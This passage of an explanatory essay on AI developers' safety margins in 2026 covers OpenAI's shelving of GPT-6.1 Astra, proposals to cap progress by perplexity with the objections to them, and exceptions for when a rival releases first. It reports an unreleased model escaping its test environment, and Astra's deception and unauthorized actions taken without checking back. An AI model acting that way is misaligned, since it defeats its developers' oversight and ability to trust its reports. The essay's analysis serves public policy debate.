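OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how such decisions work in practice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to Constantin's account of the framework rewrite, OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20% to its computing needs. The company accepted this substantial burden before it had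 confirmed that Astra met the threshold. But it was also responding to the escape, so the threshold may not have been its main reason for acting.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering staying within authorized limits and reporting its own actions.

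OpenAI's complaint was about how the model behaved, not what it could do, so this was not a capability buffer. The comparison with an earlier model is still useful to regulators, because a rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last one doesn't require anyone to decide how much deception is dangerous. But a developer whose last model behaved badly could pass by repeating its faults. The rule also needs to allow for chance variation in scores, or a harmless one-point difference could block a release.

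The episode shows that a voluntary standard can stop a commercially important launch, though only for weeks in this case, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the episode doesn't show how large a margin the company requires.

OpenAI has also started to apply checks before it decides whether to release a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the same day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A safety margin here could prevent accidents that happen long before customers get access.

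### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI next proposed a margin that all developers would share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing AI models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text they have not seen. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

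To calculate perplexity, testers record the probability (p) that the AI model gave to each token that actually came next. They then take the average over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If the model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% to the three correct next tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Better predictions give lower scores. Researchers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss* when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

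Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gave log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much more recent model. The total improvement since the original ChatGPT is therefore only 0.23, and an error of 0.02 would be almost a tenth of it. Such errors are easy to introduce because scores depend on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) made this objection but still welcomed the measure as useful.

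On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader commitment in *People must remain in control of the future*. Limits on AI's abilities relative to humans' could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

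Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The most important is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reported the comparisons, which use a general capability score:

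| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A perplexity limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years.

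In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate this gap using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies under a cap would probably put much more effort into the other stages of training.

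That shift is another of Kaplan's objections, because he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The leverage ratio creates a similar problem when it gives banks a reason to hold riskier assets. In both cases, a company responds to a limit on one quantity by taking more of a risk that the limit doesn't count.

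Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit at almost no cost by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. As an extreme example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, described a developer training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary writing would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual way of dividing text into tokens was cheating or ordinary research.

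Larsen and colleagues worry more about improvements that companies discover but do not use while a cap is in force. When the cap rises, a developer could apply a year of saved-up improvements within weeks. The developer in the threshold example would then need much more than 8 points for growth, at a time when its recent record suggested it needed less. They also propose restricting improvements in training methods, but would support the cap without that restriction, because the delay gives people more time to prepare and a basic standard could improve later.

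Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This is a sensible way to use a crude measure, similar to how bank regulators pair the leverage ratio with risk-weighted requirements. Pachocki's proposal also allowed for "other measurements", so the two chief scientists disagree more about how much a limit could depend on perplexity than about whether perplexity is useful.

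### When a rival releases first

A company that holds back an AI model may lose customers to a rival with a smaller safety margin. The companies' policies include exceptions for this situation, which could make their margins much weaker than they appear.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

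Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on competitors. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy, it promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. This puts the duty to delay on the company best able to wait. But if three developers are roughly level, each can honestly say it isn't clearly ahead, and none has to delay.

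The argument for such exceptions is stronger for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a rival's AI model, withholding an equally capable model may prevent few attacks, although the rival might add safeguards later, and then the second release would matter more. But an agent that ignores its instructions or escapes from tests creates a new danger regardless of what competitors have released. OpenAI found deception and unauthorized actions in GPT-6.1 Astra, so a rival's launch would have been a weak reason to release it.

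OpenAI wants the same limits to apply to every company. It says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also looks towards coordination, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Competitors would need this kind of outside access before they could trust one another's restraint.

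Bank regulators faced the same problem in the 1980s, when banks from countries with low capital requirements could undercut those from stricter ones. One stated aim of the first Basel accord, in 1988, was to reduce this advantage, and it set a common minimum capital ratio of 8% that national regulators could enforce at home. The AI companies have no agreed figure and no one to enforce one.

The EU comes closest to bank-style regulation, because the Commission can act against any provider that sells in Europe, even one that hasn't signed the Code of Practice. But the Code lets providers choose their own acceptance criteria. One developer could set its limit at a score of 40% on a weapons test and another at 60%. Even if both added a generous margin, the second could still release a model that the first would hold back.
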